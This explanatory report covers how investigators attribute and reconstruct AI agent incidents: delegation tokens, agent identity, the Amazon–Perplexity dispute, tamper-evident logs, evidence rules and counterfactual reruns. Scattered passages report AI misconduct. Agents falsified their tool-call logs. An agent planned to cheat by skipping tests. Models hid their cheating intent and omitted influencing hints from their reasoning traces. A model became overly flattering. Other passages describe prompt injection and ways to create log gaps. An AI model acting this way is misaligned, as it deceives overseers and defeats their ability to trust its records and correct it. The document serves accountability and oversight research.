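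The permissions need to be precise enough for a machine to check. A user might write that the agent may handle the files of one project but not the financial folders. South and colleagues consider such sentences too ambiguous to enforce on their own, because a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts. They propose that a model translate the sentence into formal rules about which files and services the agent can reach, and that the user approve those rules. Ordinary software then enforces them even if an attacker has tricked the agent. The company can also keep every version of the rules, so an investigator can look up what the agent was allowed to do on the day of the incident.

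### A token with two agents in it

The IETF's standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) offers a compact way to record a delegation chain. Suppose employee 23 set the support agent to work. The agent sends the company's login server one token that represents the employee and another that represents itself. If the server's rules allow the combination, it returns a new token, which looks like this in simplified form:

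```
{
  "sub": "employee-23",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "order-database",
  "scope": "read-orders"
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The remaining fields restrict the token to one service and one kind of action. If a database stores these fields with each query, its records show whose authority the agent used, without help from the harness.

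Now suppose the support agent hands the writing of replies to a separate mail agent. The mail agent presents a token it received from the support agent, together with one for itself, and the server issues another:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-23",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "send-reply"
}
```

The current actor is outermost, with earlier actors nested inside it, so an investigator can trace the chain back to the employee. A plain service account leaves out the earlier actors. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only.

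But the standard doesn't guarantee a useful chain, because it also permits tokens without an "act" field. These make the agent indistinguishable from the employee, as a borrowed login does. The login server's policy determines whether a second agent can obtain wider permissions than the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials with cryptographic limits that prevent further delegation from widening the original grant, though a model may still have chosen the scope of that grant. The same survey covers VERA, a system for revoking one link in a network of delegations. If two teams share an agent and one withdraws its permission, the agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain of authority remains valid.

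Software that never requests a token of its own doesn't appear in the chain. In the earlier example from *Auditable Agents*, agent B reached an outside service through a third-party add-on. If the add-on used B's token, the token would identify only B to the service, so the harness would still have to record the add-on. Services also have to store the contents of the tokens they accept, but they should leave out the signed token itself, since anyone who could read the log might reuse it before it expired.

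### Identifying an agent to outsiders

Login servers work well inside a company, where everyone has an account. A shop or an airline that receives a request from an unknown agent needs another way to identify it. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers for this purpose. They describe identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, which mark text, images or audio, because an identifier can also accompany an agent's use of a tool or service. The approach is weak for sub-agents because, when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had a method for determining when one agent had created another. A site could therefore receive requests from a sub-agent that had no identifier.

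Bots have traditionally identified themselves to websites with a line of text in each request, which many sites use to block particular bots. Any program can copy that line, but signed requests are much harder to fake. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other, for instance on its web domain. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as its destination and the time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered those parts.

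The check ties the request to whoever controls the domain, so it helps identify the organisation. It does not identify the user, the model or the run unless the operator includes an identifier for them. An investigator who starts from the site's log would therefore still have to ask the operator for its own records.

Payment companies have gone further because they need proof of what a customer agreed to. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in signed "mandates" tied to the contents of the transaction. If an agent with a mandate for one pair of shoes orders ten, the order won't match the mandate. Other researchers have added a rule to Google's protocol that a mandate works only once, to prevent replays. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent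 against the same record of authority that a company keeps for its human staff. Because the company keeps old versions of that record, an investigator can find out whether the agent had authority at the time of the payment.

Standards bodies are still working on agent identity. The IETF published its general method for signing web requests in 2024 and set up a working group called Web Bot Auth in 2025 to adapt it to bots and agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in February 2026. The paper proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards such as OAuth and asked for public comment. None of this work requires operators to sign their agents' requests.

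### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, raises the question of whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against the assistant on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version that evaded it within a day. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sent on 31 October, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued a few days later.

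Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon also argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

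Perplexity answered that a customer's agent is the customer's business. It told the appeals court that the agent acted no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity also said users' credentials stayed on their own devices and that Amazon's real concern was showing users advertisements. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing its own shopping assistants. Civil liberties groups including the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity's legal position, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the statutes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

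For an investigator, Amazon has the better argument about records. If a customer disputes an order and Amazon's log contains only the customer's session, Amazon can't tell whether the customer or the assistant placed it. But a site can also use an agent's identifier to block it, for commercial reasons as easily as for safety. Perplexity's customers would have had little reason to want their assistant identified if that got it blocked.

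The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and barred the assistant from its customers' accounts, holding that a user's permission did not replace Amazon's. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the record before it, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

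The ruling is narrow. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, expects courts to look more closely at what the supplier's software does and, past some undefined point, to treat the supplier as the legally relevant actor. Server logs could then become central evidence, because they would show how much of the navigation Perplexity's computers directed.

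On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

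Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored credentials without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. A law could require agents to identify themselves but also forbid sites from refusing them without a good reason. The Ninth Circuit had neither question before it.

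### When only the text is left

Tokens and signatures don't help identify an agent once someone has copied its output into a report or an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, which is meant to put the identification into the text itself. The method is for systems in which several agents contribute to one document.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of weighted options. Each agent in the system has a secret key that, together with the preceding tokens, determines a slight shift in these weights. Readers don't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds all the keys can use it to work out which agent wrote each passage and in what order. The auditor slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the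 best-matching agent changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to guess from the text alone got less than 33% right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, are a fairer comparison. The better of the two came within about two to seven percentage points of the method in every setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key. The signal had no significant effect on the model's accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

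An investigator usually wants to know more than who wrote a sentence. In a separate test, Nian, Cao and colleagues tried to identify the agent responsible for each failed run from its transcript. With the agents' names included, the three procedures they tried were right 33% to 54% of the time. After the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% without tracing, and to between 21% and 24% with it. Tracing recovered some of the lost accuracy, but a blind guess in a team of four would be right 25% of the time, so nobody should assign blame based on such a result.

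The method also requires every agent to add its signal while writing, which takes control over how the model picks its tokens. Many companies that rent a model don't have that control. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not study attackers who remove or forge it. In the support case, the leaked email might be too short to score reliably. Even a perfect result would identify only the agent that wrote the email, not the employee or company behind that agent.

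### Anonymity, theft and small developers

Identifying users reduces privacy even for people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might use an agent to look up an illness or a lawyer, and if each request contains the user's name, every site can keep a history of these requests and compare it with other sites' records. South and colleagues acknowledge this concern about systems that rely on a central login provider. They suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from which the holder can reveal only the relevant part. A site could then learn that the agent acts for a real person without learning who. This works well for routine visits, but if investigators are to identify the person, someone has to keep a record linking the person to the credential. That record becomes a target for thieves and for officials with weak grounds for requesting it. Verifiable credentials also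 need extra work to match the established methods for renewing and revoking tokens.

A stolen token makes a thief's actions look like the agent's, and a valid signature may make the false record more convincing. Short expiry times, single-use credentials and tokens restricted to one service limit what a thief can do. These measures don't help against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent still holds valid credentials. An investigator should therefore treat a signature as evidence that a key was used, and also ask who, or what text, could have influenced the software that held the key.

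Small developers have reason to fear that large sites will accept only agents from companies they know. Chan and colleagues list concentration of power among the possible effects of their measures. Open standards keep the cost of identification low, since anyone with a web domain can publish a key and free software for OpenID Connect already exists, but developers still need permission from the sites. Amazon turned away an agent from Meta, and a two-person firm would have far less leverage.

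### Authority and cause

Suppose all of this had worked in the support case. The mail service's log would contain the second token above, with employee 23, the support agent and the mail agent in the right order and every signature valid. The customer's address would still have gone to a stranger, and the token would not show why. Nian and colleagues argue that delegation tokens in general cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. Proof that a party had permission to act does not establish whether it caused the outcome.

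The answers can point to different parties. If the order database returned the wrong customer's record, both agents may have acted within their permissions while the fault lay in a system not named in the mail token. If the incoming email contained hidden instructions, the person who caused the leak had no authority and does not appear in the chain. Several agents can also together cause harm that none would have caused alone. Nian and colleagues say that investigators then need to recover a network of interactions instead of a single chain. Finding which part of that network made the difference requires causal analysis, such as rerunning the incident with one input changed. The investigator can still use the token to identify whose records to request first.

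## Protecting records from alteration

Records are useful to an investigator only if nobody has changed them since the incident. In the support case, several parties might want to change them. An outside attacker who hid instructions in the incoming email would like to delete that email from the log. Employee 17 approved a draft containing another customer's details and may wish the log showed a rejection. The company faces a complaint and would look better if the log showed that the supplier's harness had sent the email without approval. An agent can also alter its own log if it has write access. Some agents in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face falsified records of their tool calls.

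The attacker has to break in, and the employee may only be able to read the log, but the company may own the server, run the software and hold the keys. Older designs for secure logs didn't deal with a dishonest owner. They assumed that the logging computer could be trusted until someone broke into it, and they protected only the entries written before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead treat whoever runs the log as untrusted from the start. They accept that nobody can realistically stop an owner from destroying or altering files it holds, so they aim for tamper evidence, which means that an outsider who checks the log will notice the change.

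### Separate storage

The simplest protection is to keep the log in a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. This guards against accidents as well as attacks. Many harnesses can roll an agent back to an earlier state after a mistake, which removes the later part of the session history. If the audit log were part of that history, the rollback would erase the evidence of the mistake. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness keep its log and its list of active approvals where the agent can't modify them.

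An append-only rule depends on the system that enforces it. An administrator may be able to switch the rule off, and someone with direct access to the disk can edit the files without going through the store. Companies were selling "write only" logging appliances by 2009, and Crosby and Wallach objected in their conference slides that the security of these appliances depended on the hardware working correctly. A company can reduce the risk by giving control of the store to a different team or firm. To detect a change afterward, an auditor still needs something to compare the log with.

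### Hash chains

The same text always gives the same hash, or fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the current entry together with the previous fingerprint:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

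Suppose employee 17 in the support case had instead rejected draft B, but a software fault released it anyway. A technician at the supplier, which hosts the log, then changes "rejected" to "approved". The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, while SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64.

| i | Entry | Original h_i | h_i recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
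| 1 | Harness held draft B for review | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee 17 rejected draft B (now "approved") | 93b4 | 41d8 |
| 3 | Harness released draft B | e05a | b6f2 |

An auditor checks the log by recomputing every fingerprint from the entries. If the technician changed only the text, the auditor gets 41d8 for entry 2 while the log still has 93b4, so the auditor finds a mismatch there. If the technician also replaced 93b4 with 41d8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because H(41d8 || e_3) is b6f2 and the log has e05a. The technician can replace that value too, and then the log passes every check. The calculation requires no secret, and an ordinary computer can redo a million fingerprints in seconds.

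A hash chain therefore gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole log, unless somebody else has a copy of the last fingerprint, e05a. That fingerprint depends on every entry before it, so the copy is enough to expose a change to any of them. The auditor needs a copy of the log itself to recover the original entry.

Deleting the end of a log is even easier. If the technician removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and no sign remains that the harness released the email. The usual remedy is to end each run with a closing record, so that a log without one looks incomplete. Sharif's draft format, for example, recommends a closing record with a hash that covers the whole session. A crash can also leave a log without its closing record, so a missing one gives an auditor reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. An outside copy of the latest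 fingerprint is better evidence, because a shortened log no longer contains that fingerprint.

### Digital signatures

The harness or a separate recorder can also sign each fingerprint with a private key. The technician in the example can still calculate b6f2 but can't sign it without that key.

Someone who steals the key can sign forged entries that look as good as real ones. Companies usually keep the key in a hardware device that signs data without revealing the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the logging computer can still use the device to sign forged entries. Another remedy is to change the key often and destroy the old one each time. If the recorder deleted Monday's key on Monday night, someone who breaks in on Tuesday can forge Tuesday's entries but not Monday's.

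None of this stops the supplier, who owns the key, from changing the entry, recomputing the chain and signing it again. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their integrity scale, above hash-chained ones, because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking is too high for a log signed by the company that keeps it, since the third party learns only that the company signed the current version. The scale would be more useful with a fifth level for logs whose fingerprints an independent party also holds.

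### Merkle trees

Independently checking a plain hash chain gets slow as entries accumulate. An auditor who has last week's fingerprint and today's must process every entry in between to confirm that one leads to the other. Crosby and Wallach solved this problem by adapting the Merkle tree, an older structure, to logs that keep growing.

In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the log's operator supplies the entry and three hashes, one each for entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the outcome equals the root.

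Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries (about 2^20) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof contains no other entries, so the support company could prove that one email was in its log without handing over everyone else's correspondence. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

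The operator could still keep two versions of the log, each with its own root, and give valid proofs from whichever version it chose. Crosby and Wallach's main innovation was an efficient proof that a later root extends an earlier one. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends five hashes, which cover entries 1–2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5–6 together, and entry 7. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, the first three entries haven't changed.

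They also devised a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. This would suit a company that has to erase customer data after a fixed period but doesn't want to be suspected of erasing evidence.

### Outside timestamps and public logs

These proofs work against a dishonest owner only if someone outside has the old roots. One solution is for the company to send the latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The service never sees the entries. If the supplier had obtained a timestamp for e05a at 10:10 on the day of the leak, it could not later pass off the chain ending in b6f2 as the log from that morning.

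Entries written since the last timestamp can still be changed. With hourly timestamps, a forger has at most an hour to alter an entry. That limit would be good enough in the support case, because the recipient reported the email the next day and the supplier had no reason to alter the log before then. It would be less reassuring if the supplier had noticed the fault at once.

A more determined company could keep two logs, get timestamps for both, and produce the more flattering one in a dispute. A public transparency log makes this much harder. The operator publishes each new root where everyone sees the same one, and outsiders demand proof that it extends the last. Crosby and Wallach also describe a version without publication, in which auditors share roots with each other to check whether the operator has shown them different histories. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), the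 same kind of Merkle tree is used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company that runs agents could publish only the roots and keep the entries private.

Crosby and Wallach require at least one incorruptible auditor, and some auditor has to check every root. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular entry, it can change that entry without being detected, however good the cryptography is.

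### False and missing entries

A log can be wrong even when all its hashes, signatures and timestamps are valid. If an employee closes the review window without answering and the harness records this as consent, the hash chain will preserve the error. The usual remedy is to compare the log with a second source that doesn't depend on the same software, such as the review tool's record of which button the employee pressed.

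Cryptography also can't protect an event that nobody logged. Shah and Kathrotia describe three ways an attacker can create gaps in the log: steering the agent to a route the harness doesn't record, manipulating a model that extracts log fields so that it omits one, or flooding the harness with so many events that the log's buffer overflows. They list unlogged routes and flooding as open problems.

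The deployer can partly remedy this by blocking every route to the outside except a gateway that logs each call, and by regularly comparing the gateway's log with the mail service's. If the mail service sent 412 emails and the gateway recorded 411, someone should look for the unrecorded email. The deployer can also have the harness refuse to run a tool call until the log store confirms it has saved the entry. This prevents unnoticed gaps, but an attacker who floods the log can then halt the agent. A company may reasonably accept that risk for payments but not for a tool that only looks up opening hours.

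### What protection costs

Protecting the log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. When they moved the signing to other hardware, the rate rose to 10,500 a second, so signing had taken roughly five-sixths of the processing time. Even at the slower rate, one 2009 core could keep up with more than a thousand agents that each wrote one entry a second.

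Delays were also short in recent tests on agents. Typical delays were microseconds for Shah and Kathrotia's design, which links its records in a hash chain, and milliseconds for the gateway that Nian and colleagues tested, which signs its entries.

Few agent systems protect their records from alteration. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. This protection takes little computing, so the more likely obstacles are that customers don't ask for it and that independent checking also requires people and contracts. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't cover independent checking, because they explicitly leave out the case of an operator who can rewrite the store.

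### Getting a log into evidence

If the customer whose data leaked sues, the log must meet a court's requirements as well as an auditor's. In US federal courts, the party offering a record must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party says it is. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes this as a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

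A party can authenticate computer output under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the process or system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a written certification instead of a live witness, but the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable. A company can therefore authenticate a log without a hash chain, but a chain with outside timestamps gives it a much better answer if the other side alleges tampering.

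Courts also consider the chain of custody, the history of who held the evidence from its collection to the trial and what they did with it. The person who exports an agent's log should note its source, the time and the software used, calculate the file's fingerprint, and keep the original untouched while analysts work on a copy. Each later holder can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. US courts generally give evidence less weight when there is a gap in custody, and exclude it only when the gap is serious.

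A fingerprint taken at export can't reveal changes made before then. If the technician changed "rejected" to "approved" the week before, the fingerprint will match the altered file. Good custody protects the log after collection, but protection before that depends on the hash chain and whoever held its fingerprints.

Someone will usually also have to explain the log, because a judge or juror can't be expected to know whether "accepted" means that the mail service delivered the email or only queued it, or which events the harness doesn't record. An engineer who knows the system may be able to explain the entries. Conclusions that require specialised knowledge, such as why the agent picked the wrong customer, need an expert whose methods meet Rule 702's reliability requirements.

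### Proposed Rule 707

The rules are less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Suppose the company's lawyers give the trace to a model, which concludes that the supplier's harness caused the leak. A paralegal who can't explain how the model works then reports this conclusion to the court. Rule 702 would apply if an expert relied on the model, but Furman acknowledges that it doesn't clearly apply to the paralegal.

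The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. The first draft, released for public comment in August 2025, covered "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought that term was too broad. Some saw no existing problem that required a rule, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

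On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. It would also require notice to the other side. The accompanying note lists what a court would usually consider, including which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party with a poor trace would find these questions hard to answer.

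The redraft covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, so most of an agent's log would fall outside it. The model's diagnosis of the leak is probably an expert opinion, but a harness entry recording that an email went out at 10:09 isn't.

No version of Rule 707 is in force. The committee above Furman's also declined to recommend action when it met on 3 and 4 June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* records that the advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. The prospects look poor, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"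 the judiciary's AI rules.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes using the hearsay rules, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Furman's committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework already has ways to separate statements courts should admit from those they should exclude. Under this approach, the company could probably still use the leaked email to prove what the agent sent, since the email's truth is not at issue. It would have more trouble using the agent's closing summary to prove that the agent followed the rules.

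The committee is also working on draft Rule 901(c), which covers claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate evidence, including text, and so could apply to a disputed log. The party making the claim would first need evidence to support it. The party offering the log would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The committee sees no need to adopt the rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Under such a rule, a company with an outside timestamp from the day of the leak could show that the log already existed in its present form that day. If the only copy had been on the company's own server, it would have to rely much more on its employees' testimony.

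## Working out why an agent failed

The support company now has an authentic log of the run in which a customer received someone else's details. To explain the leak, an investigator builds a timeline, looks for the first error without which the leak would not have happened, lists possible causes of that error and tests them. The investigator can often test a cause by rerunning the agent many times with one thing changed, which accident investigators in other fields, such as aviation, can seldom do.

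### The timeline and the decisive error

The timeline combines logs from the harness, the database and the mail service. It should start before the run, because a supplier may have changed the model or the system prompt the previous evening. Each entry should show whether a tool recorded the event or it appears only in the model's output.

Long runs need to be condensed before anyone can follow them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a timeline that condenses a run of 1,881 actions into seven periods. One period covers 260 actions, and the model spent most of them looking for a phone number.

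The investigator then looks for the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose the database returned the wrong customer's record at entry 2 of the support log, and employee 17 approved the draft at entry 5 without noticing. Correcting either step would have prevented the leak, but entry 2 came first, so it is the decisive error. This rule is useful for finding where things went wrong but not for assigning blame, since the employee's job was to catch this kind of mistake.

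A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which faults spread further in longer chains of agents, and in which blind retries repeated the original error.

### Automated failure attribution

Reading a log of several hundred steps takes a person hours, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The best-known test is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The researchers then tried three procedures, in which a model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first decisive error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

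The best procedure for naming the agent responsible for the failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. In a log of fifty steps, a random guess at the step would be right 2% of the time, so the models did better than chance. But a company that disciplined a supplier based on such a result would usually be blaming it for the wrong step. Shah and Kathrotia add that long-context models also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a second set of traces annotated by people.

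These scores come from early methods and older models. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores don't show the limit of what a current model can do. But some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs, and a better model can't recover an input that nobody recorded.

Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records are meant to supply those inputs by linking each step's output text to its input text. In the support case, an investigator could start from the leaked address in draft B and follow the links back to the database result, and then to the query that produced it. If the address had come from an old memory entry instead, the links would lead there.

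These records had a 98.3% success rate in Shah and Kathrotia's own test, but that test used planted faults, so the result isn't comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When. Natural failures are harder to diagnose, partly because people can reasonably disagree about which error was decisive. However detailed the links are, they show only which text was in the model's context, and a model may have been influenced by only two of forty pieces of text.

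### Three kinds of cause

After finding the decisive step, an investigator still has to work out why it happened. Ezell and colleagues adapt an approach from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The adapted approach sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example in the support case | Change that would test it |
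|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | A new system prompt asks for "full order details" in replies | Restore the old prompt |
| Context | The task, the tools, the information available | The database returned another customer's record | Supply the right record |
| Cognitive error | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model confused two customers with similar names | Make the names clearly different |

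The cognitive error is the last step before the harm, but it arises from the other two factors. This is the most useful idea in the framework, because investigators can easily end their analysis at "the model got confused." Two similar names in one search result are a context factor that the company can remove right away, whereas it can't retrain the model.

The kinds of factor overlap. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training), which is part of the system but also encodes a task. They advise putting a factor in whichever category best helps someone find a fix. A prompt injection likewise has a context factor (the hostile text) and a system factor (the harness that failed to screen it), and different parties can act on each.

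System factors are the hardest to identify. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had trouble explaining why, and suggested that several training changes that each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. Even with complete conversation logs, an outside investigator could not have discovered this.

### Changing one thing and running it again

An investigator can use a counterfactual test to find out whether the failure would still have happened if one thing had been different. The investigator restores the agent's context as it stood before the decisive step, changes one input, and runs the model from that point many times, with simulated tools so that no real emails go out.

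Suppose the incoming email in the support case contained an odd sentence asking for "everything on file". The investigator runs the agent 200 times with the original email and 200 times with that sentence replaced by a harmless one of the same length. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Runs | Leaks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 200 | 46 | 23% |
| Sentence replaced | 200 | 8 | 4% |

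The sentence raises the failure rate by 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 25. The investigator could have learned almost nothing from a single rerun, since the agent usually doesn't leak even with the original email. Twenty runs of each version would also have been too few, because a difference of 5 leaks to 1 could easily be due to chance.

If the sentence never prevents a leak, then (0.23 − 0.04) / 0.23, or about 83%, of the leaks under the original email would not have happened without it. The sentence was therefore probably a cause of the leak in this incident, though the agent still leaks 4% of the time without it.

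Suppose the investigator also tries a stricter database filter, which returns only the record for the order in question, and the leaks stop. By the same calculation, the loose filter accounts for 100% of them. The two shares add up to 183% because most of the leaks needed both the sentence and the loose filter. The investigator therefore can't use these percentages to divide the blame between the sender and the supplier.

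### Why an identical rerun is hard

The investigator compares rates partly because they can seldom reproduce the original run exactly. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A saved random seed helps only if the model provider lets customers set one.

Small numerical differences remain even with the randomness turned off. Computers round decimals, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later step then builds on different text.

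The server can also hold state that the text log does not show. Models store intermediate calculations in a cache to avoid repeating them, and some serving systems keep this cache when the harness rolls an agent back. Shah and Kathrotia describe an audit of seven families of open-weight models. In 25 of 63 cases, leftover cache from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. An investigator who replayed only the text of those requests would have seen the model behave properly and might have concluded that the log was wrong.

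The outside world also changes, so a website may have a new layout by the time anyone investigates. A rerun may send a query that the original run didn't, and there will be no recorded answer to it. In some of its tests, Anthropic had another model invent tool results, which it acknowledges may produce unrepresentative behaviour.

Providers also retire models, and a successor is a bad substitute. When Anthropic replayed one transcript from the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to an attack, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. On a transcript from a different model, Opus 5 almost never held back. An investigator with access only to Opus 5 would have wrongly concluded that the first situation posed no danger, would have got the second about right, and could not have told which result to trust.

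### What a reasoning trace is worth as evidence

An agent's reasoning trace sometimes shows why it did something. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping tests appeared openly in its trace.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far reasoning traces can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

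Therefore, a trace that contains a plan to cheat is strong evidence of the plan, particularly if the actions match, but a trace that omits a motive is weak evidence that the motive was absent. The questions in the experiment were easy enough to answer without much written reasoning. A model that needs to work through a long attack may reveal more, but investigators still should not assume that its trace would show a motive if there were one.

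Training can make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intention to cheat. Developers therefore try not to train on traces, but they can do so by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused this in a fraction of the company's training runs, and that the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April to rebuild the system. Anyone who relies on a trace should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its traces.

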